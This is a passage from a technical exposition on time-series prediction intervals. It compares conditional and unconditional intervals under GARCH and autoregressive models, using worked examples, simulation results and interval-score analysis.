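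$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{3\left[1-(\alpha+\beta)^2\right]}{1-(\alpha+\beta)^2-2\alpha^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. In the example this is $3\times0.0975/0.0775=3.77$.

A kurtosis of 3.77 makes little difference to a 95% interval. Over the long run, about 94.8% of values fall within ±1.96, and widening the band to about ±1.98 would raise that to 95%. The difference is larger further out. Roughly 0.6% of values lie beyond ±3, more than twice the share under a normal distribution. The limits of a 99% unconditional interval should therefore come from the percentiles of a long simulation, or of a long record of the series, rather than from the normal distribution.

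Changing variance seems to account for most of the fat tails in the Madrid data. After removing the predictable part of the mean and the effects of a few exceptional days, Pascual and colleagues found a kurtosis of 5.96. It fell to 3.15 when they divided each return by its estimated conditional standard deviation. Their estimates also fail the condition on the denominator, so with normal $z_t$ the fitted model has no finite kurtosis, although its long-run variance is finite. The long-run variance alone is then a poor guide to the extremes.

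### Simulating the distribution several steps ahead

Conditional distributions have the same property from the second step onwards. The value at $T+2$ is normal once $\sigma_{T+2}^2$ is known, but that variance is still uncertain at the forecast origin, so the forecast distribution is a mixture of normal distributions. If the next-step variance is 1, the kurtosis is 3 at one step, 3.06 at two, 3.40 at ten and 3.61 at twenty, and it continues to rise towards 3.77. The half-widths in the table of variance forecasts all use 1.96, so they are approximate beyond the first row.

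No simple formula gives the exact limits. Bollerslev and Baillie (1992), in *Prediction in dynamic models with time-dependent conditional variances*, derived the moments of the forecast error and used them to correct the normal limits, a method known as a Cornish–Fisher expansion. Simulation is now the usual choice because it needs no new algebra when the model changes:

1. Start from the known value of $\sigma_{T+1}^2$.
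2. Draw a value of $z_{T+1}$ and multiply it by $\sigma_{T+1}$ to get $\varepsilon_{T+1}$.
3. Put $\varepsilon_{T+1}^2$ and $\sigma_{T+1}^2$ into the variance equation to get $\sigma_{T+2}^2$, and continue in this way up to $T+h$.
4. Repeat the whole path many thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated values at $T+h$ as the limits.

The forecaster can draw the $z$ values from a normal distribution or resample them from the standardised residuals, which are the past innovations divided by their estimated standard deviations. Pascual and colleagues compared resampling with the normal approximation on simulated GARCH series. When the $z_t$ were normal and the series had 3,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation had average coverage of 94.9% at ten steps and 94.8% at twenty, so resampling could improve coverage only slightly.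 When the $z_t$ came from a fat-tailed Student distribution with five degrees of freedom, the normal approximation was inaccurate even at one step. Its 80% intervals contained 84% of outcomes and its 99% intervals contained 98%, compared with 79.9% and 98.9% for resampling. The shape of the innovations can therefore matter more for a GARCH interval than the mixing of variances over the horizon.

Simulation also gives intervals for totals, such as the return over the next month. A common shortcut is to multiply the one-day interval by the square root of the number of days, which assumes that today's volatility will last. In the example, this makes a 20-day interval about 15% too wide when volatility starts high and 14% too narrow when it starts low.

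### When the centre and the width both change

Many series need both kinds of model. Suppose $Y_t=0.8\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, where the innovations follow the GARCH(1,1) of the example. The GARCH innovations are uncorrelated with each other and have a long-run variance of 1, so the long-run variance of $Y$ is the same as before, $1/(1-0.64)=2.78$, and the unconditional interval is approximately $0\pm3.27$. The one-step conditional interval is

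$$0.8\,y_T\pm1.96\,\sigma_{T+1}.$$

The conditional interval's centre depends on the last value, and its width depends on past forecast errors. If the last value is 4, the interval runs from 1.81 to 4.59 when the next-step variance is 0.5, and from −0.19 to 6.59 when the variance is 3.

The conditional interval is now longer than the unconditional one whenever $\sigma_{T+1}^2$ exceeds $\bar\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, which is 2.78 here. Knowing the last value removes much of the uncertainty, so this happens only when the variance is unusually high, on about 1% of dates with these parameters. The threshold would be 1.33 if $\phi$ were 0.5, and would equal the long-run variance $\bar\sigma^2$ if $\phi$ were 0.

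For longer horizons, Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, give the standard formula, which weights each variance forecast by the effect that its innovation still has at the target date. For an AR(1) it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_{T+h}\mid H_T)=\sum_{j=1}^{h}\phi^{2(h-j)}\,E[\sigma_{T+j}^2\mid H_T].$$

The table gives the resulting half-widths, using 1.96 as the multiplier, and the next-step variance at which the conditional interval becomes longer than ±3.27.

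| Horizon | Half-width if next-step variance is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 3 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.96 | 3.39 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.51 | 4.30 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 3.09 | 5.10 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 3.25 | 5.01 | 1.02 |

The crossover falls quickly because the last value loses its predictive use faster than recent volatility does. The reduction in variance from knowing the last value is proportional to $0.64^h$, whereas the gap in the variance forecast shrinks by only 5% a step. Five steps ahead, knowing the last value barely narrows the interval, but the volatility of recent weeks still affects its length. At that horizon, the conditional interval is longer than the unconditional one on about a quarter of dates. After a turbulent start, it is 4% longer at one step and 56% longer at five.

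Chudý and colleagues warn that this formula often gives intervals that are too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the parameters, the shape of the innovation distribution and the model.

### A comparison on daily returns

McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, compared conditional and unconditional upper limits on the next day's loss for five daily series: the S&P index, the German DAX index, BMW shares, the dollar–pound exchange rate and the price of gold. The series started between 1960 and 1980 and ended between 1993 and 1997. They set each limit using the previous 1,000 returns, then checked whether the loss exceeded it. These one-sided limits correspond to one end of a prediction interval.

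The conditional method fitted an AR(1) model with GARCH(1,1) innovations and estimated the tail of the standardised residuals from the 100 largest. The unconditional method applied the same tail estimation directly to the 1,000 returns. A third method was also conditional but assumed normal innovations. The table shows how often losses exceeded the 99% limit.

| | S&P | DAX | BMW | Dollar–pound | Gold |
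|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days tested | 7,414 | 5,146 | 5,146 | 3,274 | 3,413 |
| Expected misses | 74 | 51 | 51 | 33 | 34 |
| Conditional, estimated tail | 73 | 55 | 48 | 35 | 25 |
| Unconditional, estimated tail | 86 | 59 | 55 | 35 | 25 |
| Conditional, normal innovations | 104 | 74 | 86 | 56 | 43 |

McNeil and Frey repeated the exercise for 95% and 99.5% limits, giving 15 tests of each method. The number of misses differed significantly from the expected number, at the 5% level, in 11 tests of the conditional method with normal innovations, 3 of the unconditional method and none of the conditional method with an estimated tail. By a simple count of misses, the unconditional limits did fairly well, and much better than conditional limits with the wrong distribution shape.

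The unconditional limits did worse on the timing of misses. McNeil and Frey's plots, which include the crash of October 1987, show that losses tended to exceed these limits several times in a row during periods of stress, because a limit based on 1,000 days of returns adjusts slowly. A test that only counts misses cannot detect such runs, but the tests later associated with the economist Peter Christoffersen can.

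The direction of the normal version's error also depended on the level. For BMW, losses exceeded its 95% limit 210 times, when 257 were expected, and its 99% limit 86 times, when 51 were expected. The 95% limit was too high and the 99% limit too low, as in the simulations with Student innovations. A forecaster who models the changing variance correctly still has to get the shape of the innovations right.

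## Choosing what to condition on

An interval can have 95% coverage given one conditioning set and different coverage given another, so a forecaster needs a reason to prefer one set. Kabaila (1999), in *The Relevance Property For Prediction Intervals*, starts from the view, widely shared by time-series practitioners, that a useful interval should relate to what actually happened during the sample period rather than to what might have happened. Kabaila calls this the *relevance property* and gives it a precise mathematical form for series whose variance depends on the past.

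### What the relevance property demands

After a day that is 10 degrees warmer than average, the unconditional 95% interval contains the next day's temperature only 73% of the time. Its 95% coverage is an average over all the histories the weather station could have recorded, including mild days and cold spells. Higher coverage after those other histories doesn't help someone who has to plan for tomorrow's temperature. The conditional interval contains the next day's temperature 95% of the time after days like today.

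Kabaila and Syuhada (2009), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals*, write the requirement out for models in which the future depends on the last $p$ values. If $L$ and $U$ are the limits of the interval, then

$$P_\theta\big(L\le Y_{T+h}\le U\mid \text{last }p\text{ values}=y\big)=1-\alpha$$

for every parameter value $\theta$ and every history $y$. This is stricter than MathWorld's definition, which averages over the histories. The earliest work that Kabaila and Syuhada cite in favour of the stricter requirement dates from 1979. De Luna, in *Prediction Inference for Time Series*, objects to classical intervals on similar grounds, because they guarantee coverage only on average over hypothetical repetitions of the forecast.

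If relevance is the aim, the way to judge an interval is to work out its coverage history by history. The 2004 paper by Kabaila and He turns this into a single number, the average squared difference between the conditional coverage and 95%. Overcoverage in one state cannot cancel undercoverage in another, as it can in a simple count of hits. (An earlier paper, Kabaila and He (2001), in *On Prediction Intervals for Conditionally Heteroscedastic Processes*, asks whether the same intervals also follow from average coverage and the shortest expected length.)

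Average coverage is still useful. Gonçalves and Ng cite the econometrician Phillips's view that unconditional inference helps in evaluating methods, while conditional inference has a role in applications.

### Degrees of conditioning

The relevance property does not by itself settle how much of the history to use. Consider an AR(2) series with normal innovations of variance 1:

$$Y_t=0.5\,Y_{t-1}+0.3\,Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t .$$

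The process $Y_t=0.5Y_{t-1}+0.3Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, whose innovations $\varepsilon_t$ have mean 0 and variance 1, has a long-run variance of 2.24. Multiplying the equation by $Y_{t-1}$, averaging, and dividing by the long-run variance gives $\rho_1=0.5+0.3\rho_1$, so the correlation between neighbouring values is $\rho_1=0.5/0.7=0.714$. A forecaster who knows only the last value expects the next one to be $0.714\,y_T$, with variance $2.24\,(1-0.714^2)=1.10$. A forecaster who knows the last two values is uncertain only about the innovation, so the variance is 1.

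| Conditioning set | Centre | Half-width | Typical departure of coverage from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.94 | 9.2 points |
| Last value | $0.714\,y_T$ | 2.05 | 1.5 points |
| Last two values | $0.5\,y_T+0.3\,y_{T-1}$ | 1.96 | 0 |

The last column is the square root of Kabaila and He's measure, with coverage calculated given the last two values. All three intervals have exactly 95% coverage on average. The interval that uses only the last value also has exactly 95% coverage given any last value, so it is fully conditional by that standard. Its coverage varies only when we also condition on the second-to-last value.

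Suppose the last value is 2 and the one before it was −2. The one-lag interval runs from −0.63 to 3.48. The expected next value is only $0.5\times2-0.3\times2=0.4$, so the interval is centered too high, and its coverage is 84.7%. The two-lag interval is centered on 0.4 and runs from −1.56 to 2.36.

| Value before a last value of 2 | Expected next value | Coverage of the one-lag interval | Coverage of the unconditional interval |
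|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 89.8% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 94.2% | 97.4% |
| −2 | 0.4 | 84.7% | 99.4% |

The last row is an extreme case, since fewer than one in a thousand values of 2 follow a value of −2 or below. In 95% of histories, the one-lag interval's coverage is between 92% and 96%. The last row also shows that using more information can lower coverage in some states. In that row, the unconditional interval is wide and happens to be centred near the expected value, so it contains the outcome more often than the one-lag interval does.

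A forecaster may also have to condition on less because data arrive late. If the latest available values of this series are $Y_{T-1}$ and $Y_{T-2}$, the forecast of $Y_{T+1}$ is a two-step forecast with error variance $1+0.5^2=1.25$, and the half-width is 2.19. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) treats this case for an AR(1). The older and newer forecasts are both right on average given the value each is based on, but the newer one is better because it is based on more information.

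Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove a general version of this result. They score a quantile forecast with a loss whose expected value is smallest when the forecast is the correct quantile. If one conditioning set contains another, and the forecaster derives the correct quantile from each, the forecast from the larger set has a lower expected loss unless the two forecasts are identical. The result applies to each limit of a 95% interval, because the limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

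Extra information can change the distribution without changing a given interval limit. In a version of one of Holzmann and Eulert's examples, the outcome comes with equal probability from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or from one with mean −1.96 and standard deviation 2. Both have a 97.5th percentile of 1.96, so learning which one applies does not change the upper limit of the central 95% interval. The lower limit is −1.96 for the first distribution and −5.88 for the second.

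Holzmann and Eulert's theorem assumes a correct model, and their tests also assume negligible estimation error. With real models, a forecast that is correct given very little information can be worse than a slightly wrong one that uses more. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compare three forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on S&P futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. The simplest uses the 1% quantile of the previous 250 days' returns. The others use a GARCH model and a model based on intraday prices, both with normal innovations.

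| Method | p-value of the calibration test | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of the last 250 days | 0.321 | 5.11 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.09 |
| Model using prices within the day | 0.003 | 4.02 |

The test checks whether each forecast is the right quantile given the forecast itself. It rejected the two models with the lower losses and did not reject the 250-day quantile, which had the highest loss. Dimitriadis and Puke attribute the ranking to the 250-day quantile's limited ability to distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. They warn that bank regulation based on calibration tests could therefore reward the least informative method.

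### How much history is enough

Extra history is useful only if it changes the forecast distribution. In an AR(p) with known parameters, that distribution depends only on the last $p$ values. For the next value of the AR(2) series, it is enough to know the sum $0.5\,y_T+0.3\,y_{T-1}$. That sum doesn't determine the centre of the two-step forecast, which is $0.55\,y_T+0.15\,y_{T-1}$.

Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, argue for judging an interval by its coverage given all available observations. For an AR(p) with known parameters, this equals coverage given the last $p$ values. The two differ when the forecaster estimates the parameters, because the estimates also depend on earlier observations.

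Kabaila and Syuhada point out that the last $p$ values are also enough in an ARCH(p) model, Engle's original version, where the variance depends on the last $p$ squared innovations. In a GARCH model, no fixed number of values is enough. For example, suppose $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.10$, $\beta=0.85$ and today's return is zero. If today's variance is 0.5, tomorrow's is 0.475 and the interval is ±1.35, but if today's variance is 3, tomorrow's is 2.60 and the interval is ±3.16. Today's return is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from earlier returns.

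The weights shrink with age, however, so squared returns from more than $k$ days ago carry only a fraction $\beta^k$ of the total weight. When $\beta=0.85$, the last 10 returns carry 80% of the weight and the last 29 carry 99%. With the estimate of 0.887 for the Madrid index, the last 39 carry 99%.

All of these rules assume that the model is right. A forecaster who mistakes the AR(2) series for an AR(1) will conclude that the last value is sufficient, and will give the one-lag interval believing it fully satisfies the relevance property. One sign of this mistake is that the forecast errors are predictable.

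### Correcting a forecast whose errors are predictable

The autocorrelated errors that Gonçalves and Ng study can arise when a model omits a lag or a slowly changing common influence. The standard interval ignores the last error, so it is unconditional with respect to that error even when the model uses a lot of other information.

Their correction needs no new model for the series:

1. Fit the original model and calculate its residuals $\hat e_t$.
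2. Estimate the correlation $\hat\rho_1$ between each residual and the one before it.
3. Add $\hat\rho_1\hat e_T$ to the forecast of the next value.
4. Multiply the error variance by $1-\hat\rho_1^2$ when calculating the width.

In large samples, this correction reduces the average squared error of a one-step forecast whenever neighbouring errors are correlated, even if the errors do not follow an AR(1) process. The corrected interval is narrower than the standard one, and both have 95% coverage on average.

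Gonçalves and Ng show what happens without the correction by calculating the coverage of the standard 95% interval given a last error of −2, when the errors follow an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.8.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage without the correction | 84% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

These figures correspond to an innovation variance of 0.5, so the last error is 1.7 long-run standard deviations below zero. (The table's heading gives 0.5 as the standard deviation, but the paper's formula would then give one-step coverage of only 53%.) The last error is unusual but not extreme, yet the standard interval misses three times as often as it should at one step.

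The correction restores 95% conditional coverage only if its model of the errors is correct. In one simulation, the errors followed an AR(2) with weights 1.3 and −0.4, but the correction assumed an AR(1). It raised one-step-ahead coverage, conditional on the last two errors, from 69% to 91%. Coverage stayed below 95% because the correction uses the last error but ignores the one before it. The one-lag interval in the AR(2) example fell short for the same reason, and repeating that example's calculation with these weights and known parameters also gives 91%.

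Alvarez and Ferman (2024), in *On "Imputation of Counterfactual Outcomes when the Errors are Predictable"*, stress that in large samples the gains in average accuracy and width hold even if the model of the errors is wrong, but conditional coverage is valid only if the model is right. They propose a sensitivity analysis that measures how wrong the model would have to be to change a study's conclusions.

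A wrong model of the errors can do more harm at longer horizons. Neighbouring values of those AR(2) errors have a correlation of 0.93, so a forecaster who extends the AR(1) correction to ten steps assumes that $0.93^{10}$, or nearly half, of the last error remains. The true correlation ten steps apart is 0.15. With known parameters, the overcorrection makes the average squared error about 8% larger than with no correction. Gonçalves and Ng avoid this by estimating the ten-step correlation directly from the residuals, which in large samples cannot do worse than making no correction.

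The effect of the correction depends on the size of the last error as well as on the autocorrelation. In their study of German reunification, Gonçalves and Ng modelled both GDP growth and the logarithm of GDP. In the growth model, the last error before reunification was 1.03, and the correction moved the estimate of 1991 growth without reunification from −1.72 to −1.54. In the logarithm model, the residuals had an autocorrelation of 0.72, but the last one was only 0.025 and the correction made little difference.

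### The cost of using more information

The forecaster must estimate at least one coefficient for each predictor added to the conditioning set. As a rough rule, estimating one more coefficient from $n$ observations adds about $1/n$ of the innovation variance to the average squared error of a one-step forecast. Including a second lag with weight $\phi_2$ removes about $\phi_2^2$ of the innovation variance, so it reduces the average error only if $n$ exceeds roughly $1/\phi_2^2$. That threshold is about 11 observations for a weight of 0.3 and 400 for a weight of 0.05. With ten years of monthly data, or 120 observations, a forecaster may therefore do better to leave out a predictor whose true weight is small but not zero.

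Gonçalves and Ng found a drawback of this kind when they simulated a model with many series in which the errors of the series of interest had an AR(1) coefficient of 0.6. The table shows coverage given the last error, for a sample with 50 dates and 20 comparison series and for one with 200 dates and 50 series.

| Sample | Steps ahead | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
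| Short | 1 | 86% | 92% |
| Short | 10 | 91% | 85% |
| Long | 1 | 89% | 95% |
| Long | 10 | 94% | 94% |

Ten steps ahead, less than 1% of the last error remains, so a correction can barely improve the interval. In the short sample, the correction lowered coverage by six percentage points.

Some information in the data was also unavailable at the forecast origin. Statistical agencies publish first estimates of figures such as GDP and revise them over the following months or years. A forecaster who tests a method on today's version of the series conditions on numbers that nobody had at the time.

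Suppose a series follows an AR(1) with $\phi=0.8$ and $\sigma=1$, and the first published figure for each date differs from the final one by an independent error with variance 0.5. The interval $0.8\,y_T\pm1.96$ has 95% coverage in a test that uses final figures. In real time, the forecaster has to use the first figure for $y_T$, so the forecast error has variance $1+0.64\times0.5=1.32$ and coverage falls to 91%. If the figures for earlier dates are already final, the best forecast combines the first figure for $y_T$ with the forecast of $y_T$ from the date before. An interval around this forecast with a half-width of 2.16 has 95% coverage given the information available at the time.

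### Other series and assumed futures

The conditioning set can also include other series. If changes in one country's exports tend to precede changes in another's output, the forecaster can use the latest export figures just like another lag. Gonçalves and Ng study a different case, in which errors are correlated across series at the same date. They look back at past events, so they also observe the other countries' output at the date being predicted. Given those values, the standard interval again has the wrong centre and usually the wrong coverage.

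The distortion in this case does not fade with the horizon, because it depends on the other series' errors at the target date. If two errors have a correlation of 0.8 at each date, knowing one reduces the standard deviation of the other by 40%, whether the target is one step or ten steps after the event. Without the correction, coverage can therefore be nearly right at one horizon and poor at the next, depending on the other series' errors at those dates.

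A forecaster cannot use this information in a genuine forecast because the other series' values at $T+h$ are still unknown at the origin, so they can only be assumed. In macroeconomics, a "conditional forecast" often means a forecast based on such an assumption, such as the distribution of inflation if interest rates or the oil price follow a particular path over the next two years. The conditioning set then contains both the observed past and the assumed future path.

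A small example shows how such an interval differs from a conditional interval in the usual sense. Let inflation follow

$$Y_{T+1}=0.5\,Y_T+0.6\,X_{T+1}+u_{T+1},$$

where $X_{T+1}$ is next period's unpredictable change in the oil price, with variance 1, and $u_{T+1}$ is an independent shock with variance 0.64. Both are normal with mean zero. Given the past alone, the variance of inflation is $0.36+0.64=1$ and the interval is $0.5\,y_T\pm1.96$. Given the past and an assumption that the oil price will not change, the centre is the same but the interval narrows to ±1.57.

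The narrower interval assumes that the oil price stays the same, and it has 95% coverage in periods when that happens. If the forecaster makes that assumption every time and the price moves as usual, coverage is 88%. An interval for a scenario leaves out the uncertainty about whether the scenario will occur, so it can be narrower than the conditional interval even though the forecaster knows nothing more.

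In past data, high interest rates often accompany high inflation because the central bank raised rates in response to it. Conditioning on a high-rate scenario in a purely statistical model can therefore raise the inflation forecast, even if a decision to raise rates would lower inflation. Forecasting the results of a decision requires a model of its effects as well as a conditional distribution.

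## When the conditional interval is shorter, and what length leaves out

In a stationary autoregression with normal innovations of constant variance, the conditional interval is shorter than the unconditional one on every date. When volatility changes over time, the conditional interval is usually shorter on average but longer on dates when volatility is high. If a series has a rare, extremely volatile state, the conditional interval can be longer even on average.

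The result for autoregressions follows from the law of total variance and holds whenever past values help to predict the next one. For forecasts one step ahead, it holds even if the innovations are not normal, as long as their distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Adding independent variation to such an innovation cannot make it more likely to fall within a given band around zero.

For the GARCH(1,1) series with changing volatility, a long-run variance of 1, $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.85$, the conditional interval is on average only 3% or 4% shorter than the unconditional one. Its average half-width is roughly 1.91, compared with about 1.98 for the unconditional interval. The conditional average can't exceed 1.96, because an average standard deviation can't exceed the square root of the average variance.

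### A series with two states

A simpler series lets us calculate every number. On each date, the next value is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of either 1 (calm) or 3 (volatile). The two states are equally likely, and the forecaster knows the state before forecasting.

The conditional interval is ±1.96 in the calm state and ±5.88 in the volatile one. The unconditional interval is a fixed band ±$b$ that misses 5% of outcomes on average:

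$$\tfrac12\cdot2\,[1-\Phi(b)]+\tfrac12\cdot2\,[1-\Phi(b/3)]=0.05 .$$

Almost all the misses come from the volatile state, so the band can miss 10% of volatile outcomes. That requires $b/3=1.645$, or $b=4.93$.

A forecaster could also choose the intervals with the shortest average length that still give 95% coverage on average across states. Like conditional intervals, these depend on the state, but they need not have 95% coverage in each state.

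| Rule | Half-width, calm | Half-width, volatile | Average half-width | Coverage, calm | Coverage, volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1.96 | 5.88 | 3.92 | 95% | 95% |
| Fixed band | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.93 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Shortest on average | 2.30 | 5.28 | 3.79 | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The conditional interval is 21% shorter on average than the fixed band. The third rule cuts the average length by another 3% by allowing more misses in the volatile state and fewer in the calm one.

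### Why the shortest rule has uneven coverage

Suppose the forecaster moves both limits outward by a small amount $\delta$ in state $s$, which has probability $p(s)$. The average half-width rises by $p(s)\,\delta$. Average coverage rises by $2\,p(s)\,f_s(b_s)\,\delta$, where $f_s(b_s)$ is the probability density of the outcome at the limit $b_s$. The coverage gained per unit of extra length is therefore proportional to the density at the limit.

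At the limits of the conditional interval, the conditional density is 0.058 in the calm state and 0.019 in the volatile one. An extra unit of length therefore adds three times as much coverage in the calm state. The forecaster can widen the calm interval slightly, narrow the volatile one by more, and keep the same average coverage. Such changes reduce the average length until the densities at the limits are equal.

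Let the limits be $z_1$ standard deviations from zero in the calm state and $z_3$ in the volatile one. Equal density means

$$\varphi(z_1)=\tfrac13\,\varphi(z_3),\qquad\text{so}\qquad z_1^2=z_3^2+2\ln 3,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Combining this with the requirement of 5% misses on average gives $z_1=2.30$ and $z_3=1.76$. The volatile half-width is $3\times1.76=5.28$.

The rule has lower coverage in the volatile state because raising coverage there requires a larger increase in interval length. A miss in that state may do the most harm to someone who depends on the interval.

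### Kabaila and He's counterexample

One might hope to justify the conditional interval without the relevance property, by asking only for correct average coverage and the shortest average length. Kabaila and He show that this does not work in general, even when the parameters are known. The two-state series already suggests why, and their counterexample is a time series in which the last value determines the state:

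$$Y_{t+1}=\tfrac12Y_t+\left(1+\tfrac12Y_t\right)\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where the innovations are standard normal. This is a *bilinear* process, meaning that it contains a product of a past value and an innovation. Given a last value of $y$, the next value is normal with mean $\tfrac12y$ and standard deviation $s=|1+\tfrac12y|$. The standard 95% interval is therefore $\tfrac12y\pm1.96\,s$.

The equal-density argument gives a different interval with the same centre. Its half-width is

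$$s\,\sqrt{2\ln(7.36/s)}$$

when $s$ is below 7.36, and zero otherwise. The constant 7.36 makes average coverage 95%.

| Last value | Conditional standard deviation | Half-width, standard | Half-width, shortest on average | Coverage of the shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.92 | 3.23 | 89% |
| 8 | 5 | 9.80 | 4.40 | 62% |
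| 13 | 7.5 | 14.70 | 0 | 0% |

Once the standard deviation exceeds about 4.5, the shortest rule gives narrower intervals as uncertainty grows. When the last value is 13, its interval shrinks to a single number. Such values are rare, so they hardly affect average coverage. In 100,000 simulated forecasts, the average width is 3.79 for this rule and 4.00 for the standard interval, and both contain about 95% of outcomes. The unconditional interval has an average width of 5.45.

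A forecaster who wants the standard interval therefore needs a criterion other than average coverage and length. One option is to require 95% coverage after every history. Another is to replace length with a measure that also accounts for how far outcomes fall outside the interval.

### When the conditional interval is longer on average

Suppose the standard deviation is 100 on 3% of dates and 1 on the rest, and the forecaster again knows which applies. The conditional half-width is 196 in the rare state and 1.96 otherwise, so the average is $1.96\times(0.97+3)=7.78$. The fixed band needs a half-width of only 2.30. It contains 97.9% of outcomes in the ordinary state and 1.8% in the rare state, or 95% overall.

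The fixed band is 70% shorter on average because its width hardly depends on how volatile the rare state is. A state that occurs on 3% of dates can add at most 3 percentage points to the miss rate, however volatile it is. A half-width below 2.32 therefore keeps the overall miss rate within 5%, even if the rare standard deviation is a million. The average conditional half-width, by contrast, grows in proportion to that standard deviation.

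The rule with the shortest average length goes further and gives a single point in the rare state. The outcome's density there never exceeds 0.004, compared with 0.027 at the ordinary limits, so the same added length gains more coverage in the ordinary state. This rule reduces the average half-width to 2.25 and coverage in the rare state to zero.

The reversal doesn't require a standard deviation as extreme as 100. If the rare state occurs on 3% of dates, the conditional interval is longer on average once that state's standard deviation exceeds about 3.75. The state's probability matters more. If a standard deviation of 100 occurred on 10% of dates, the fixed band would have to contain half of the outcomes on those dates to keep 95% coverage overall. Its half-width would be 67, compared with an average of 21 for the conditional interval.

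If the series is normal with mean zero and only its standard deviation changes, a reversal is impossible when the fixed band ±$b$ covers at least 84% of outcomes in every state. The chance of a miss rises at an increasing rate with the standard deviation until the standard deviation reaches $b/\sqrt2$, where coverage is 84%, and at a decreasing rate after that. If no state is past that point, the average miss rate is at least as high as the miss rate at the average standard deviation. To keep the average miss rate at 5%, $b$ must therefore be at least the average conditional half-width, which is 1.96 times the average standard deviation.

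The two-state series passes this check, with 90% coverage in the volatile state, but the rare-state series fails it badly. A failure is a reason to look at coverage in each state before treating a short fixed band as an improvement, though it doesn't prove that the conditional interval is longer on average.

### The interval score

The *interval score* charges for length and for misses. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ with stated coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

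$$S=(U-L)+\frac2\alpha\,(L-Y)_++\frac2\alpha\,(Y-U)_+ ,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. A lower score is better. At 95%, $2/\alpha=40$, so a temperature interval 11.8 degrees wide scores 11.8 if it contains the outcome and 51.8 if it misses by one degree.

The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the correct limits optimal. Raising the upper limit by a small $\delta$ always costs $\delta$ in width, and it saves $2\delta/\alpha$ whenever the outcome is above the limit. The expected cost and saving balance when

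$$P(Y>U)=\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

which is 2.5% for a 95% interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit. Allen and colleagues express this by writing the score as a sum of two quantile losses, each with its lowest expected value at the correct quantile.

For a normal outcome with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score has a short formula. Let the interval extend $z$ standard deviations either side of the mean. The expected distance by which the outcome exceeds the upper limit, counting zero when it does not, is $\sigma\{\varphi(z)-z[1-\Phi(z)]\}$. The lower limit contributes the same amount, so

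$$E[S]=2z\sigma+\frac4\alpha\,\sigma\,\{\varphi(z)-z[1-\Phi(z)]\}.$$

If $z$ is the correct multiplier, $1-\Phi(z)=\alpha/2$. The last term then equals $-2z\sigma$ and cancels the width, leaving

$$E[S]=\frac4\alpha\,\varphi(z)\,\sigma .$$

At 95% this is $80\times0.05845\,\sigma=4.68\,\sigma$. In the temperature example, the expected score is 14.0 for the conditional interval and 23.4 for the unconditional one, the same ratio as their widths.

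In the two-state series, the average standard deviation is 2, so the conditional interval scores 9.35. Scoring the other rules requires the full formula in at least one state, because their limits are not the correct quantiles there.

| Rule | Average width | Average penalty | Average score | Score, calm | Score, volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 7.84 | 1.51 | 9.35 | 4.68 | 14.03 |
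| Shortest on average | 7.58 | 2.04 | 9.62 | 4.89 | 14.35 |
| Fixed band | 9.87 | 2.51 | 12.38 | 9.87 | 14.88 |

The conditional interval has the best score in both states. In the volatile state the fixed band is narrower, at 9.87 against 11.76, but its larger penalty for misses outweighs the difference in width.

In the rare-state series, average length and average score give opposite rankings. The conditional interval scores 18.6, the fixed band 97.9 and the rule with the shortest average length 100.5. The fixed band misses the outcome by an average of 2.33, counting hits as zero, which is about 31 times the average for the conditional interval.

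Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026), in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, plot average width against this average miss distance. They prove that no rule can improve on the true conditional interval in one without doing worse in the other. A rule that did would have a lower expected interval score, but the correct limits already minimise that score. In the two-state series, the shortest rule is narrower than the true conditional interval, but its average miss distance is 0.051 instead of 0.038. The fixed band is worse on both measures.

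Small errors in width have little effect on the expected score. For a normally distributed outcome, making the interval 10% too wide raises the expected score by 1.7%, and making it 10% too narrow raises it by 2.2%. A forecaster may therefore need a long record to detect a modest error in width from scores alone.

### Why more information cannot worsen the expected score

Suppose one forecaster knows the last value of a series and another knows the last two. If the second forecaster uses the correct quantiles given both values, the resulting interval has the lowest possible expected score given those values. Its expected score is therefore no higher than that of the first forecaster's interval after every pair of values, so it is also no higher on average.

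This argument underlies Holzmann and Eulert's theorem on larger conditioning sets. The theorem also covers the unconditional interval, which is the case where the smaller set is empty.

Average length has no such property. In the rare-state series, learning the state makes the correct interval more than three times as long on average, while its expected score falls by 81%. Counting misses doesn't show the benefit of information either. Holzmann and Eulert point out that a larger conditioning set should not be expected to bring the observed miss rate closer to its target, since correct forecasts from either the smaller or the larger set have the right rate.

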